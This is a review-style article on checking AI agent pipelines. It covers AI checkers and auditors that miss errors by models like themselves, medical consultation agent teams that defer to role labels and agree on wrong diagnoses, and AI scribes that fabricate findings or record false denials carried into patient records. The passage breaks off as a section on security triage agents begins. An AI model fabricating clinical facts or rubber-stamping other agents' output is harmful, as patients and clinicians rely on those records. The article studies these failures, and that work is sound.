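Each check also uses time and computation. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives the maximum value of a check as λ(1 − *g*)μρ. Here λ is the loss from a wrong output, *g* the chance that the receiving agent makes its own mistake, μ the chance that its input is wrong, and ρ the share of wrong inputs that the check catches. If 5% of inputs are wrong, the check catches 75% of them and the agent itself errs 2% of the time, the check is worth up to 3.7% of the loss from a wrong output. This could justify a slow check on a cancer diagnosis but not on a routine log entry. The arithmetic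 and consistency checks in *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) took only about 25 milliseconds each, but they could not determine whether a solution started from valid premises.

That formula leaves out false alarms, which can do more harm than the added work of checking. Gong and colleagues calculated the effect of deleting messages that a system suspects are wrong. On database queries, deleting a wrong message raised accuracy by 10.9 points, while deleting a correct one lowered it by about 21. Deletion therefore raises accuracy overall only if more than 21/(21 + 10.9), or about 66%, of the deleted messages are wrong. On one set of multi-step questions, deleting a wrong message gained only 1.7 points, and the threshold was 94%.

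Real checkers can fall far below that. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), six agents wrote entries in simulated radiology records. Each agent worked alone, but other staff would have relied on its entries. Fixed rules and a second language model checked every entry before it reached the record. These checks reduced the share of tasks with a serious error from 19.4% to 13.2%, but 68% of their blocks stopped correct entries.

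These false alarms did not measurably reduce the number of tasks completed correctly, because the agents could revise a blocked entry and try again. But the extra work raised the slowest agent's time per task from 348 to 481 seconds, not counting the checker's own time. In one case, the safeguards wrongly blocked an agent's summary four times. The agent asked for clarification and avoided a serious error, but never saved the summary.

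A checker may also share the weakness of the agent it checks. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models and found that checking helped least when the checker resembled the model that wrote the answer. Models that solved the problems better were more likely to accept wrong answers from models in their own family. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the different model did about as well as the mixed pair, so that model's greater ability may explain the gain.

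In the radiology experiment, Eminovic and colleagues replaced the small checker with a larger model from another company for two of the agents, but serious errors did not fall. Many of the remaining errors came from a plausible but false statement in an outside document, such as a transfer letter that gave the wrong side for a collapsed lung. The agents had usually opened the document, and 58% of their false written statements cited it. The checker could read everything the agents could, including the department's own reports, yet 17.4% of the tasks with a misleading document ended in a serious error.

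## AI consultation teams that agree on a wrong diagnosis

Doctors often discuss difficult cases with specialists from other fields, and several AI systems imitate these meetings. Every specialist agent receives the original case, so each could catch another's misreading. Zhu and colleagues tested six such systems on 100 questions from each of six medical datasets. They ran every system with four models per dataset, for a total of 14,400 cases. A separate AI agent, the auditor, looked for ten kinds of failure while the teams worked.

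### How a consultation team works

MedAgents follows a typical procedure. It picks specialties that seem to suit the question, such as radiology and surgery, and creates an agent for each. The agents answer separately and give their reasons. A coordinating agent, called the meta agent, merges the answers into a report, and the specialists say whether they agree. If one objects, the team starts another round, up to a fixed limit. A decision-making agent then gives the final answer. ColaCare works similarly but fixes the roles in advance.

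The other four systems work differently. In HealthcareAgent, a general doctor agent answers first, and supervisor agents review the answer for ethical problems, emergencies and medical errors. MDAgents sorts questions by difficulty and gives the easy ones, about 80% in this study, to a single agent. MAC and ReConcile use medical experts without specialties. MAC's agents debate until a supervisor finds that they agree. ReConcile's agents revise their answers after reading each other's, then take a vote weighted by confidence.

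All agents in a team ran on the same model. A radiology agent therefore reads a scan with the same abilities as a cardiology agent, and any advantage must come from its instructions. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of clinical second opinions, notes that most studies of medical agents create specialists by prompting alone, without dedicated training or outside validation.

A system can also choose the wrong specialists. When MedAgents was asked whether a microscope slide showed a certain change in cervical tissue, it assigned agents to radiology, internal medicine and surgery, but none to pathology. Two of the three gave the wrong answer, and it became the team's answer. In the two systems that choose roles case by case, the auditor judged 79% of the role assignments for questions about pathology images unsuitable.

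### How teams lost correct answers

The team that misread the temporal-bone photograph used MAC and ran on Qwen-3VL, a small model with 8 billion parameters. One of its agents first chose the correct option, despite describing a surgical clamp that wasn't there, and the whole team then agreed on the wrong one. Such a reversal is probably much rarer than such a misreading. For this combination of system, model and dataset, the auditor found unsupported observations in 69 of 100 cases, yet the team answered 68 of the 100 correctly, so at least 37 cases had both a flagged observation and a correct answer. Some of those flags were probably false alarms, but an agent can also be right for the wrong reason, especially when there are only two options, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the description behind it is accurate.

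In another case, a team running on GLM-4.6V had to decide whether a brain scan showed enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. The radiology agent correctly saw enlargement and a possible mass effect (pressure on the surrounding tissue). The cardiology and internal medicine agents described the ventricles as normal. The meta agent noted the disagreement and acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant, but chose "normal" because two of the three agents had.

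Two of the first readings contained the error, and the vote count carried it into the answer. The meta agent had contrary evidence in both the radiology agent's report and the scan. The synthesis step was the obvious place to catch the error, because the meta agent could have looked at the ventricles again.

Giving the radiology agent the deciding vote would have led to the correct diagnosis for this patient, but it would not be a reliable rule. In another case, about a pelvic scan, two specialists kept their answer in the second round, and the meta agent overruled them in favour of the agent labelled as the radiologist. Zhu and colleagues count this as deference to authority, because the meta agent relied on the label rather than on a check of the scan.

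Sometimes all the agents make the same mistake, and counting votes cannot expose it. One question described an infant who was well at birth but developed vomiting, seizures and jaundice after starting baby food. Agents for paediatrics, genetics and neonatology all diagnosed galactosaemia, an inability to process a sugar that comes from lactose, and reasoned that baby food had introduced lactose. But milk also contains lactose, and the infant had tolerated feeding from birth. The timing pointed to hereditary fructose intolerance, which causes illness once a child eats food containing fructose. The meta agent cited the agreement of "all three specialists" and never checked the timing.

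### What the auditor measured

The auditor, Gemini-3-Flash, read the case and the relevant messages at fixed points in each discussion and decided whether a particular failure had occurred. It did not influence the team. The ten kinds of failure came from 720 discussion logs, which GPT-5.2 labelled and two clinical experts then sorted. The experts found no other kinds in 360 further logs.

For each kind of failure, Zhu and colleagues tested the auditor on 20 steps it had flagged and 20 it had not. Three clinical experts judged every step, and their majority view served as the correct answer. They found that 48 of the 200 flags were false alarms and that 6 of the 200 unflagged steps contained a failure.

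From these results, the paper reports that the auditor caught an average of 96.5% of real failures (its sensitivity). That figure depends on the results covering equal numbers of flagged and unflagged steps. In the full study, most steps were unflagged for nearly every kind of failure, so even a small share of missed failures among them adds up to many.

A better estimate weights the flagged and unflagged groups by their shares of all steps. If the auditor flags a share *f* of all steps, the corrected rate is *f* × (upheld flags ÷ 20) + (1 − *f*) × (misses ÷ 20). For unsupported observations, this gives 0.104 × 0.65 + 0.896 × 0.10, or 15.7% of steps.

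| Failure | Cases flagged | Steps flagged | Flags upheld (of 20) | Misses (of 20) | Corrected share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported observation | 16.63% | 10.4% | 13 | 2 | 15.7% |
| Image or question ignored | 4.59% | 2.8% | 17 | 0 | 2.4% |
| Unsuitable specialist chosen | 22.71% | 22.7% | 19 | 0 | 21.6% |
| No specialist reasoning | 42.73% | 17.7% | 12 | 0 | 10.6% |
| Initial view repeated | 98.42% | 86.9% | 17 | 2 | 75.2% |
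| Conflict left unresolved | 9.33% | 8.4% | 14 | 0 | 5.9% |
| Correct minority suppressed | 5.11% | 4.7% | 14 | 0 | 3.3% |
| Deference to authority | 28.76% | 27.0% | 13 | 0 | 17.5% |
| Contradictory reasons merged | 5.48% | 4.7% | 17 | 1 | 8.8% |
| Answer reversed without new evidence | 18.53% | 14.5% | 16 | 1 | 15.9% |

The correction lowers the rate of deference by about a third but raises the rate of unsupported observations by half. By this estimate, the auditor caught about 43% of the unsupported observations, compared with 87% in the balanced sample.

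The corrected figures are rough. Finding two misses in 20 is compatible with a true miss rate from 1% to 32%, and that uncertainty alone would put the rate of unsupported observations between about 8% and 35%. Finding no misses in 20 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 17%, so suppression of a correct minority could also be much more common than 3.3%.

The experts judged single steps rather than whole cases, so the per-case rates cannot be corrected exactly. If each flagged case contained one flagged step and the auditor missed nothing, the corrected rate would be about 19% of cases for deference, down from 28.76%, and about 3.6% for suppression, down from 5.11%.

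The auditor may also have missed more errors from Gemini-3-Flash, its own model. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology images, teams running on Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-4.6V were both 75% accurate, yet the auditor found unsupported observations in 15% of the Gemini cases and 44% of the GLM cases. An auditor that misreads a scan in the same way as the agent it is checking will not notice the error. The gap could also arise because Gemini describes images better.

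### What the rates mean

The 16.63% is the share of cases in which some agent made an unsupported observation. It doesn't measure how often other agents adopted one. The rate was about 5% for text questions and 29% for images. This fits the two cases above, in which the agents had to turn a picture into words before discussing it.

The 98.42% for repeated views is the share of cases in which at least one review merely repeated an earlier view. This is less alarming than it looks, because most cases had at least three reviews. If each review independently had a 75% chance of being repetitive, 98.4% of cases with three reviews would contain at least one repetitive review.

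Repetition was also slightly more common where the teams did well. The auditor flagged repetition in 91% of the relevant steps on MedQA, where teams answered 89% of the questions correctly, and in 86% on the harder MedXpertQA, where they answered 42% correctly. An agent that agrees with a correct answer often has little to add. The rate is better evidence that the reviews seldom added anything new, and that the final agreement therefore supported the diagnosis little more than the first answers did.

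Some reviews did help, as when a ReConcile team was asked whether intubation (placing a breathing tube) worked less well in a helicopter. One agent first answered no because the difference in success rates was not statistically significant. On review, it noted that 30 attempts might be too few to dismiss two tubes placed in the oesophagus, and that speed also mattered. It changed its answer, and the team reached the correct one.

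The auditor's instructions defined deference to authority to include deference to role labels, a preference for longer or more technical answers, and, on image questions, any case in which the deciding agent accepted a specialist's description without showing that it had examined the image itself. The auditor flagged 25% of the MAC cases for deference, although MAC has no specialist roles. The experts often disagreed about this category, with an agreement score of 0.48 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

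Suppression of a correct minority probably explains only a small part of the teams' mistakes. HealthcareAgent, ColaCare, MAC and MedAgents always worked as teams and ended with a written decision. Together they gave wrong answers in 27% of cases, and the auditor flagged suppression in 5% of all cases. Even if every flagged case ended in a wrong answer, suppression would account for less than a fifth of the errors, or about an eighth after the correction for false alarms. Shared errors like the galactosaemia diagnosis may be the larger problem, although the auditor did not count them separately.

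### Deference in later rounds

The auditor found deference in 35.30% of the 4,802 first synthesis steps, 63.23% of the 310 second steps and 68.75% of the 96 third steps. Zhu and colleagues infer that the meta agent increasingly treats earlier discussion as if someone had already checked it. But a team reaches a later round only if its members still disagree, so the later figures may describe harder cases.

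The mix of questions does not explain the rise. Images made up about half of the cases at each step, and deference rose for both types of question:

| Synthesis step | Text questions | Image questions | MedAgents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12% | 59% | 42% |
| Second | 40% | 87% | 70% |
| Third | 46% | 92% | 72% |

The mix of systems does not explain the pattern either, since it also appears within MedAgents. But the questions that reach a second round may be harder than others of the same type, and a meta agent may defer more when the evidence is unclear. Comparing the first and third syntheses of the same 96 cases would test this, but the paper does not report that comparison. The change from the second step to the third is also small enough that it could be due to chance.

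### Accuracy against a single model

Zhu and colleagues also gave each dataset's questions to each model working alone. The last column below compares each system with that single model, in 24 pairings per dataset.

| Dataset | Single model | Average of the six systems | Team better / equal / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exams) | 90.3% | 89.4% | 6 / 2 / 16 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 75.8% | 73.6% | 8 / 3 / 13 |
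| MedXpertQA (advanced exams) | 40.5% | 42.1% | 13 / 5 / 6 |
| PathVQA (pathology images) | 76.2% | 73.4% | 4 / 3 / 17 |
| VQA-RAD (radiology images) | 72.0% | 72.6% | 14 / 1 / 9 |
| SLAKE (radiology images) | 87.5% | 88.6% | 12 / 3 / 9 |
| All | 73.7% | 73.3% | 57 / 17 / 70 |

On average, collaboration made almost no difference. HealthcareAgent scored lowest, at 70.2%, and the other five systems scored between 73.3% and 74.3%. MAC had the most correct answers, one more than ColaCare, so specialist roles brought no visible benefit.

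Some combinations gained or lost much more. ColaCare raised Qwen-3VL's score on SLAKE from 77% to 87%, and ReConcile raised Gemini-3-Flash's score on VQA-RAD from 69% to 79%. HealthcareAgent lowered Qwen-3's score on PubMedQA from 76% to 62%. With about 100 questions per combination, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Other studies are somewhat more favourable to teams. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026), teams beat a single agent running on the same model in 23 of 36 comparisons. A team scored highest on each of the three tasks, but there were three team designs for each single agent, so chance alone would often put a team first. On questions about patient records, the best team scored 95.0%, compared with 93.5% for the same model alone.

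Greater accuracy did not mean fewer hallucinations. The hallucination rate clearly fell in four of the 36 comparisons, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and clearly rose in eight, among the other three models. On one task, the rate was 0.153 for GPT-5.4-mini working alone and 0.297 for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B working alone. No team design changed either model's rate by more than 0.053, so using a better model made more difference than combining several copies of a weaker one.

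The benefit of using a team also depends on model size, and the size that gains most differs between question sets. *MedMASLab* (2026) tested five team designs with four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. The gains were largest with the 32-billion-parameter version on MedQA and with the 7-billion-parameter version on a set of harder questions with images. The paper suggests that the advantage of teams may shrink as single models improve.

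Even a clear gain would not show that discussion was the cause, because a team also uses more computation. The single model in the study by Zhu and colleagues gave only one short answer. A fairer comparison would include a vote among several separate answers, as Becker and colleagues did in their debates. *AI Consilium* raises the same objection and cites a large benchmark in which agent systems were only moderately more accurate, while using more than ten times as many tokens and taking more than twice as long to respond.

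Agents can be more useful when they divide the work than when they discuss it. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a system that assigned each task to its own worker agent. The tasks were finding information, extracting data and calculating doses. With 5 tasks at once, the divided system was right 90.6% of the time and the single agent 73.1%. With 80 tasks, the figures were 65.3% and 16.6%. This large advantage is only weak evidence about consultation, because the workers did not have to agree on one diagnosis.

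### From exam questions to patients

The questions in the six datasets are much tidier than clinical care. Zhu and colleagues converted them all to multiple choice and kept only the image questions with a fixed set of answers. A doctor looking at an unclear scan can ask for another view, wait for a blood test or consult the patient's earlier records. These teams had to choose an option using only the information they were given. The format also makes agreement look stronger than it is. In one case, three agents chose the same answer about lymph nodes in oesophageal cancer although they relied on incompatible staging rules, and the meta agent dismissed the differences as a matter of terminology.

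Some recent tests come closer to clinical practice. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) had a single agent manage four simulated emergencies, interpreting text, sound and images in real time. The agent stabilised patients and solved complex cases. A similar test of consultation teams would show whether they notice when new results contradict their first reading.

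Google DeepMind's co-clinician uses two agents, one that talks to the patient and one that monitors the conversation to keep it within safe limits. In a randomised study of 120 simulated video visits, with ten doctors playing the patients, the system did worse than experienced physicians, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AI co-clinician beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*. The second agent does not offer its own diagnosis, so the result doesn't show whether a panel of diagnosing agents is reliable.

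Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, which simulates a panel of doctors, is closer to the systems in the audit. Medical Economics reports that it reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, and that its cost per case was 19.1% lower. But the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so the comparison is a poor guide to ordinary practice.

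Agent teams are also moving towards use in hospitals. *AI Consilium* lists a deployed system called CLARITY, which directs patients to suitable care and supports consultations. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* describes a team for cognitive screening that can run on a hospital's own computers. Neither reports a trial of whether agreement among the agents improves diagnoses for real patients.

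### What clinicians can check

Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to treat even a unanimous answer as a hypothesis. They first recommend comparing the findings each agent reports with the original case before considering the conclusion. If an agent names no specific feature of an image, its answer should count as unverified. If an early observation turns out to be false, the team should start again with the corrected facts, because further discussion would build on the same mistake.

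They also recommend checking how the agents voted, what the dissenters argued and whether the answer changed between rounds. A later agent's agreement should count as a second opinion only if that agent went back to the source and added something. If agents give incompatible reasons for the same answer, or reverse an answer without new information, confidence in the answer should drop and a clinician should review it.

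The study did not test whether this advice improves decisions. Some of it would be easy to follow, since software can automatically display the votes and the reasons for dissent. But checking every finding may use up much of the time the system was meant to save.

The simple checks would also miss some of the worst errors. Displaying the votes would have drawn attention to the radiology agent that saw enlarged ventricles. But in the galactosaemia case it would have shown three votes to none for the wrong diagnosis, so a doctor would have had to notice that the infant had been drinking milk since birth.

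## Errors in clinical notes written by AI and reused by other systems

Unlike the specialist agents in a consultation team, most hospital software can't go back to the original case, because often only the clinical note remains after a consultation. Many of these notes now begin as drafts by an AI scribe, a program that listens to the conversation and writes it up. A clinician edits and signs the draft, and later programs may summarise it, convert it into billing codes or use it to advise on treatment. These systems form a chain, although nobody designed them as a team. If the patient needs an interpreter, the chain starts with the interpreter. A reader of the signed note usually can't tell whether a sentence came from the patient, the interpreter or the software.

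### Interpreter errors that reached the note

Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, tested whether interpreters' errors reach the clinical notes that AI scribes write. They scripted five scenes in which a Spanish-speaking patient or parent talks to an English-speaking clinician through an interpreter, and included 20 interpreter errors across the scenes. Three medical students acted out the scripts, and the team played the recordings to two commercial scribes. Scribe A officially supported Spanish, and scribe B ran on GPT-4o. Two investigators then checked which errors appeared in the notes.

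| Planted errors | In scribe A's notes | In scribe B's notes |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 11 (55%) | 12 (60%) |
| 10 in patients' speech | 8 (80%) | 10 (100%) |
| 10 in clinicians' speech | 3 (30%) | 2 (20%) |
| 9 omissions | 6 (67%) | 7 (78%) |
| 7 substitutions | 4 (57%) | 4 (57%) |
| 4 additions | 1 (25%) | 1 (25%) |

In one scene, the patient mentioned not hearing well and sometimes having a ringing in the right ear. The interpreter passed on only the ringing. Scribe B recorded the ringing and nothing else about hearing, but scribe A added that the patient had "no other hearing problems", turning the interpreter's omission into a denial. A false denial is worse than an omission because it gives a later doctor a reason not to ask about the patient's hearing. The recording included the patient's own statement about not hearing well. The clinician could have caught the error by having the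 interpreter read the summary back to the patient.

Both scribes produced a similar denial in another scene. The clinician asked about black stools (a possible sign of internal bleeding) and bright red blood. The interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no, but the scribes recorded that the patient had denied both symptoms. Rabotin and colleagues counted these unsupported denials as interpreter errors that the scribes had carried into the note. Under a stricter definition, the totals fall to 9 for scribe A and 11 for scribe B.

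An AI scribe receives audio in both languages, so it can sometimes recover what the interpreter left out. Scribe A did so twice, recording a child's wheezing and the yellow crust on a rash, which the parent had mentioned only in Spanish. More often, both scribes used the English version. That would explain why they repeated most interpreting errors in patients' speech, where the English was wrong, but few in clinicians' speech, where the English was the original. The models may also give more weight to some speakers than to others. The investigators saw only the finished notes, so they couldn't tell whether a scribe had failed to transcribe the Spanish or had transcribed it but left it out of the note.

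The low rates for clinicians' speech are less reassuring than they look because they leave out interpreting errors that reach the patient but not the notes. In one scene, the interpreter told the patient to take Tylenol every four hours instead of every six. Both notes recorded six hours, so neither counted as carrying the error, and the next clinician would not learn from them that the patient had heard the wrong instruction.

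The twenty planted errors show that a scribe can repeat an interpreter's mistake but can sometimes avoid doing so. The two scribes' totals differ by only one error, which is too little to tell which scribe is better. The team chose the errors deliberately, and even if they had been a random sample, scribe A's true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 77%. The difference between patients' and clinicians' speech is harder to attribute to chance, at least for scribe B.

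The experiment also had no human comparison. A clinician who spoke no Spanish would have had only the interpreter's version and could not have recorded the wheezing or the crust. The experiment used the scribes available in August 2025, and newer versions may behave differently.

### Errors that scribes add themselves

Scribes also make mistakes without an interpreter. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviews how the purchasing agency Supply Ontario selected scribes for the province's health workers. The agency gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the notes that the vendors sent back. All 20 approved vendors had submitted notes with inaccuracies:

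- Twelve vendors' notes named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine vendors' notes contained fabrications, such as a referral for therapy or the statement that there were "no masses found", which nobody had discussed.
- Seventeen vendors' notes missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

These figures are numbers of vendors, not notes, so they don't show how often a scribe makes mistakes in daily use. The test may also have made the products look better than they are. Vendors generated the notes without the evaluators watching. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but a vendor could still have run a recording several times and submitted the best result.

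Accuracy made up 20 of the 530 points in the vendor scoring, compared with 159 for a vendor's presence in Ontario. Vendors did not need a minimum score for accuracy, and those approved averaged 12 out of 20. Guidelines told doctors to review the notes, but the software did not make them confirm that they had. The Auditor General recommended requiring this confirmation. Supply Ontario agreed to study whether that was feasible but refused to give accuracy more weight.

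The audit presents England as a better example because the health service there tells its organisations to use only scribes registered as medical devices. But *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that none of the 27 scribes in use is regulated as a medical device.

In a larger count, *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. One AI model searched the notes for errors and rated their importance. That model and one from another company then each tried to refute the suspected errors rated important, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one of these errors survived in 31.3% of the notes. The figure was 24.8% excluding invented names and dates, which a patient's existing record might have prevented.

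Some notes of telephone calls described a physical examination. In another case, the clinician suggested a thumb splint but immediately chose a wrist brace instead, and two of the products recorded that the splint had been applied. There were also false denials. One patient reported inflamed knees and the examination found swelling and redness, but the note recorded that the patient denied both.

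The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. On a sample of the notes, the same model upheld 9.3% of the suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Two clinicians checked samples of the findings and agreed with 32 of 33. They also checked a sample of 13 suspected errors that the models had rejected, and judged all 13 to be genuine. So either the strict standard misses many real errors, or clinicians tend to accept whatever a reviewer flags.

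In real clinics, the treating doctor can compare the AI's draft with their memory of the visit. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 volunteer physicians to rate 356 drafts from their own visits. The physicians found omissions in 18% and fabrications in 11.5%, and judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. Among 960 notes with editing data, physicians left 14.9% unchanged. They may have read these notes and found nothing to change, since 68% of the rated drafts had no problem to correct.

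### Human notes and the case for scribes

The error rate of AI scribes is hard to judge without a human rate for comparison. Reddy and colleagues gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. The human notes scored higher for every visit, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The gap was largest for a visit about low back pain, where human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and AI notes scored 20.3, as HealthDay (2026) reports. It was much smaller for heart failure, at 38.4 to 32.8, according to epocrates.

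Some of the recordings had difficult audio. NEJM Clinician reports that two had accented speech, one had background noise, and another had speakers wearing masks. But the human writers worked in unusually good conditions, with no patient to examine while they wrote. The raters also used a version of the PDQI-9, a quality scale that can be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of emergency department notes in which two raters' scores on that scale had a correlation of only 0.07.

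A small outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, reached the opposite result. Across 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments, the scribe's averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6. The scribe notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), a comparison by a scribe vendor, found fabrications in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians'. The physicians' rate may partly reflect how the raters defined a fabrication, but it is also some evidence that human notes should not be treated as an error-free standard.

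Summaries of existing records written by people also contain errors. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians found 12 inaccuracies in summaries by other clinicians and 11 in summaries by AI.

The main benefit of scribes is less paperwork for clinicians. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites a study across several sites in which clinicians using scribes spent 13.4 fewer minutes on records for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, and a randomised trial in which two scribes improved clinicians' well-being. In a study of five hospitals, the heaviest users saved more than half an hour a day, according to HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026). But in *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44% of scribe users found errors in 10% to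 30% of their notes, though about half of the users considered the errors minor or insignificant.

### Why omissions escape review

A reviewer can check a wrong dose against the prescription, but to notice a missing symptom, the reviewer has to remember it or return to the recording. The clinician who signs the note was in the room and may remember the symptom, but a specialist who reads the note a month later was not there, and a program that summarises it has only the text.

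It is less certain that clinicians are especially bad at noticing omissions. The review *For the record* argues that they may be, because the reader has to notice what is missing. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

There is stronger evidence that AI reviewers often miss omissions. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one planted error. They tested how reliably eight designs of AI reviewer, given the transcript, scored the flawed copy lower. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the reviewers scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the instructions or having several reviewers vote did not solve the problem.

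The AI was better at finding omissions when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, instead of answering the question "is anything missing?" One version of this method detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of sound notes. A cheaper version detected 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%, but still missed nearly two-thirds of the flawed notes. Both versions also failed when a fact missing from one section appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when the examination section lacked a finding that the diagnosis relied on.

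The method also cannot recover information missing from the transcript. If the transcript contained only the interpreter's English, even a perfect comparison would not have restored the patient's remark about poor hearing.

### After the clinician signs

Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue that studies stop too early when they judge only the draft. Once a clinician signs the note, another may copy it into a later note, a referral may summarise it, and orders, billing codes, disease registries and AI tools may rely on it. If the note omits breathlessness, the next doctor may not know that the patient mentioned it, and a wrong dose may be copied into the next medication list. Sorin and Klang propose following errors from the visit through later notes, referrals and orders to see whether anyone corrected them and whether they affected care.

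Their article is an opinion piece and contains no measurements. Lee's presentation *AI in Clinical Practice*, given at a National Academies workshop in April 2026, also contains none. Lee uses the term "laundered history" for an error that a later AI summary treats as a confirmed part of the patient's past. At the same workshop, the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany gave an example of an error that could be dangerous if it spread. She and a patient had decided to stop the drug tacrolimus because of serious side effects, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus".

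Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested whether an error in a patient's record carries over into a later summary. They used the records of 300 hospital admissions from before language models wrote notes. One model reworded a passage in each record, then made a second version that also mentioned, as an open possibility, a diagnosis found nowhere else in the record. Another model summarised the hospital stay from each version. The researchers counted the cases in which the diagnosis appeared only in the summary of the version that mentioned it.

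The main summarising model repeated the false diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when that diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it rarely does, a difference that could be due to chance. Among five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for diagnoses that often accompany the main illness and from 2.5% to 23.9% for those that rarely do. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect these errors. When a different model wrote the false diagnoses, the main model repeated fewer of them, apparently because the added text was shorter.

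The result supports only part of Lee's claim. The false diagnosis persisted, but the summaries nearly always described it as a possibility, and at most 0.6% presented it as confirmed. Even a diagnosis listed as possible can cause harm. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged the planted diagnosis truly unsupported in 14. It had reached the summary in seven of those, and in five the clinician thought it likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

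Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of AI summaries accumulating in a record. They added either AI summaries of earlier notes or the same amount of text copied from those notes. When the added text made up half the record, the AI summaries lowered the final summary's rated accuracy by 0.47 points on a five-point scale, compared with the copied text. Copied notes that a model had only reworded did no measurable harm, so the problem was the summaries' content rather than their AI-written style. The summaries may have dropped details that the next reader needed, as in the mathematical chains, but the experiment did not isolate this cause.

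Later programs also introduce their own errors. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave mostly positive feedback on AI summaries of patients' records, but one summary had changed a "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe". In England, a scan found "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the insulation around the nerves, but an AI tool that reviewed the scan's summary recorded that the patient had demyelination. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* lists this among errors patients have reported.

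None of these studies follows a real scribe error through several later notes to a treatment decision. Liu and colleagues tested a single handover, with an artificial error that the record already described as uncertain. The statement "No other hearing problems" contains no such doubt, so it might spread more easily, but nobody has tested this. Omissions need no such test, because a program that reads only the note cannot report a symptom that the note leaves out. However, nobody has measured how often the patient, a test result or another doctor's note reveals the missing symptom in time.

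## Security agents that dismiss the alerts of a real attack

A wrongly dismissed security warning is less likely to be discovered than a symptom omitted from a clinical note. The patient may mention the symptom again at the next visit, but an intruder on a computer network has every reason to stay hidden.

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for intruders. It uses a security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects logs from servers, laptops and network equipment and makes them searchable. Detection rules raise an alert when these logs match a suspicious pattern, such as a burst of requests for web pages that don't exist.

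Many alerts are harmless. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for a team of triage agents, cites estimated false-positive rates from 40% to nearly 99%. To triage an alert, an analyst searches the SIEM for what else the same machine, account or network address was doing, then closes or escalates it. Staff to do this are scarce. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) puts the worldwide shortage of security professionals at almost four million.

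Chen, Long and Wang (2026) point out in *REFINE* that an agent can do much more harm by missing a threat, which may leave an intrusion under way, than by failing to close a harmless alert, which only stays in the human queue. They propose spot checks of the alerts that an agent has closed, since nobody may otherwise look at them again. When attacks are rare, spot checks take a long time to find a missed one. If one closed alert in 1,000 belongs to an attack, 100 random checks have less than a 10% chance of finding one, and a team would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance.

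### Five ways to investigate an alert

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents triage security alerts. They built ALERT-BENCH, which replays recorded logs through a working SIEM. An agent receives one alert, chooses its own searches and decides whether to dismiss or escalate. The main test used 1,247 alerts from a four-day recording of a company network under attack, of which 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were benign.

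Each of the five methods investigated every alert once, using GPT-4.1 and the same search tools. Some of the counts below were calculated from the paper's rates and scores.

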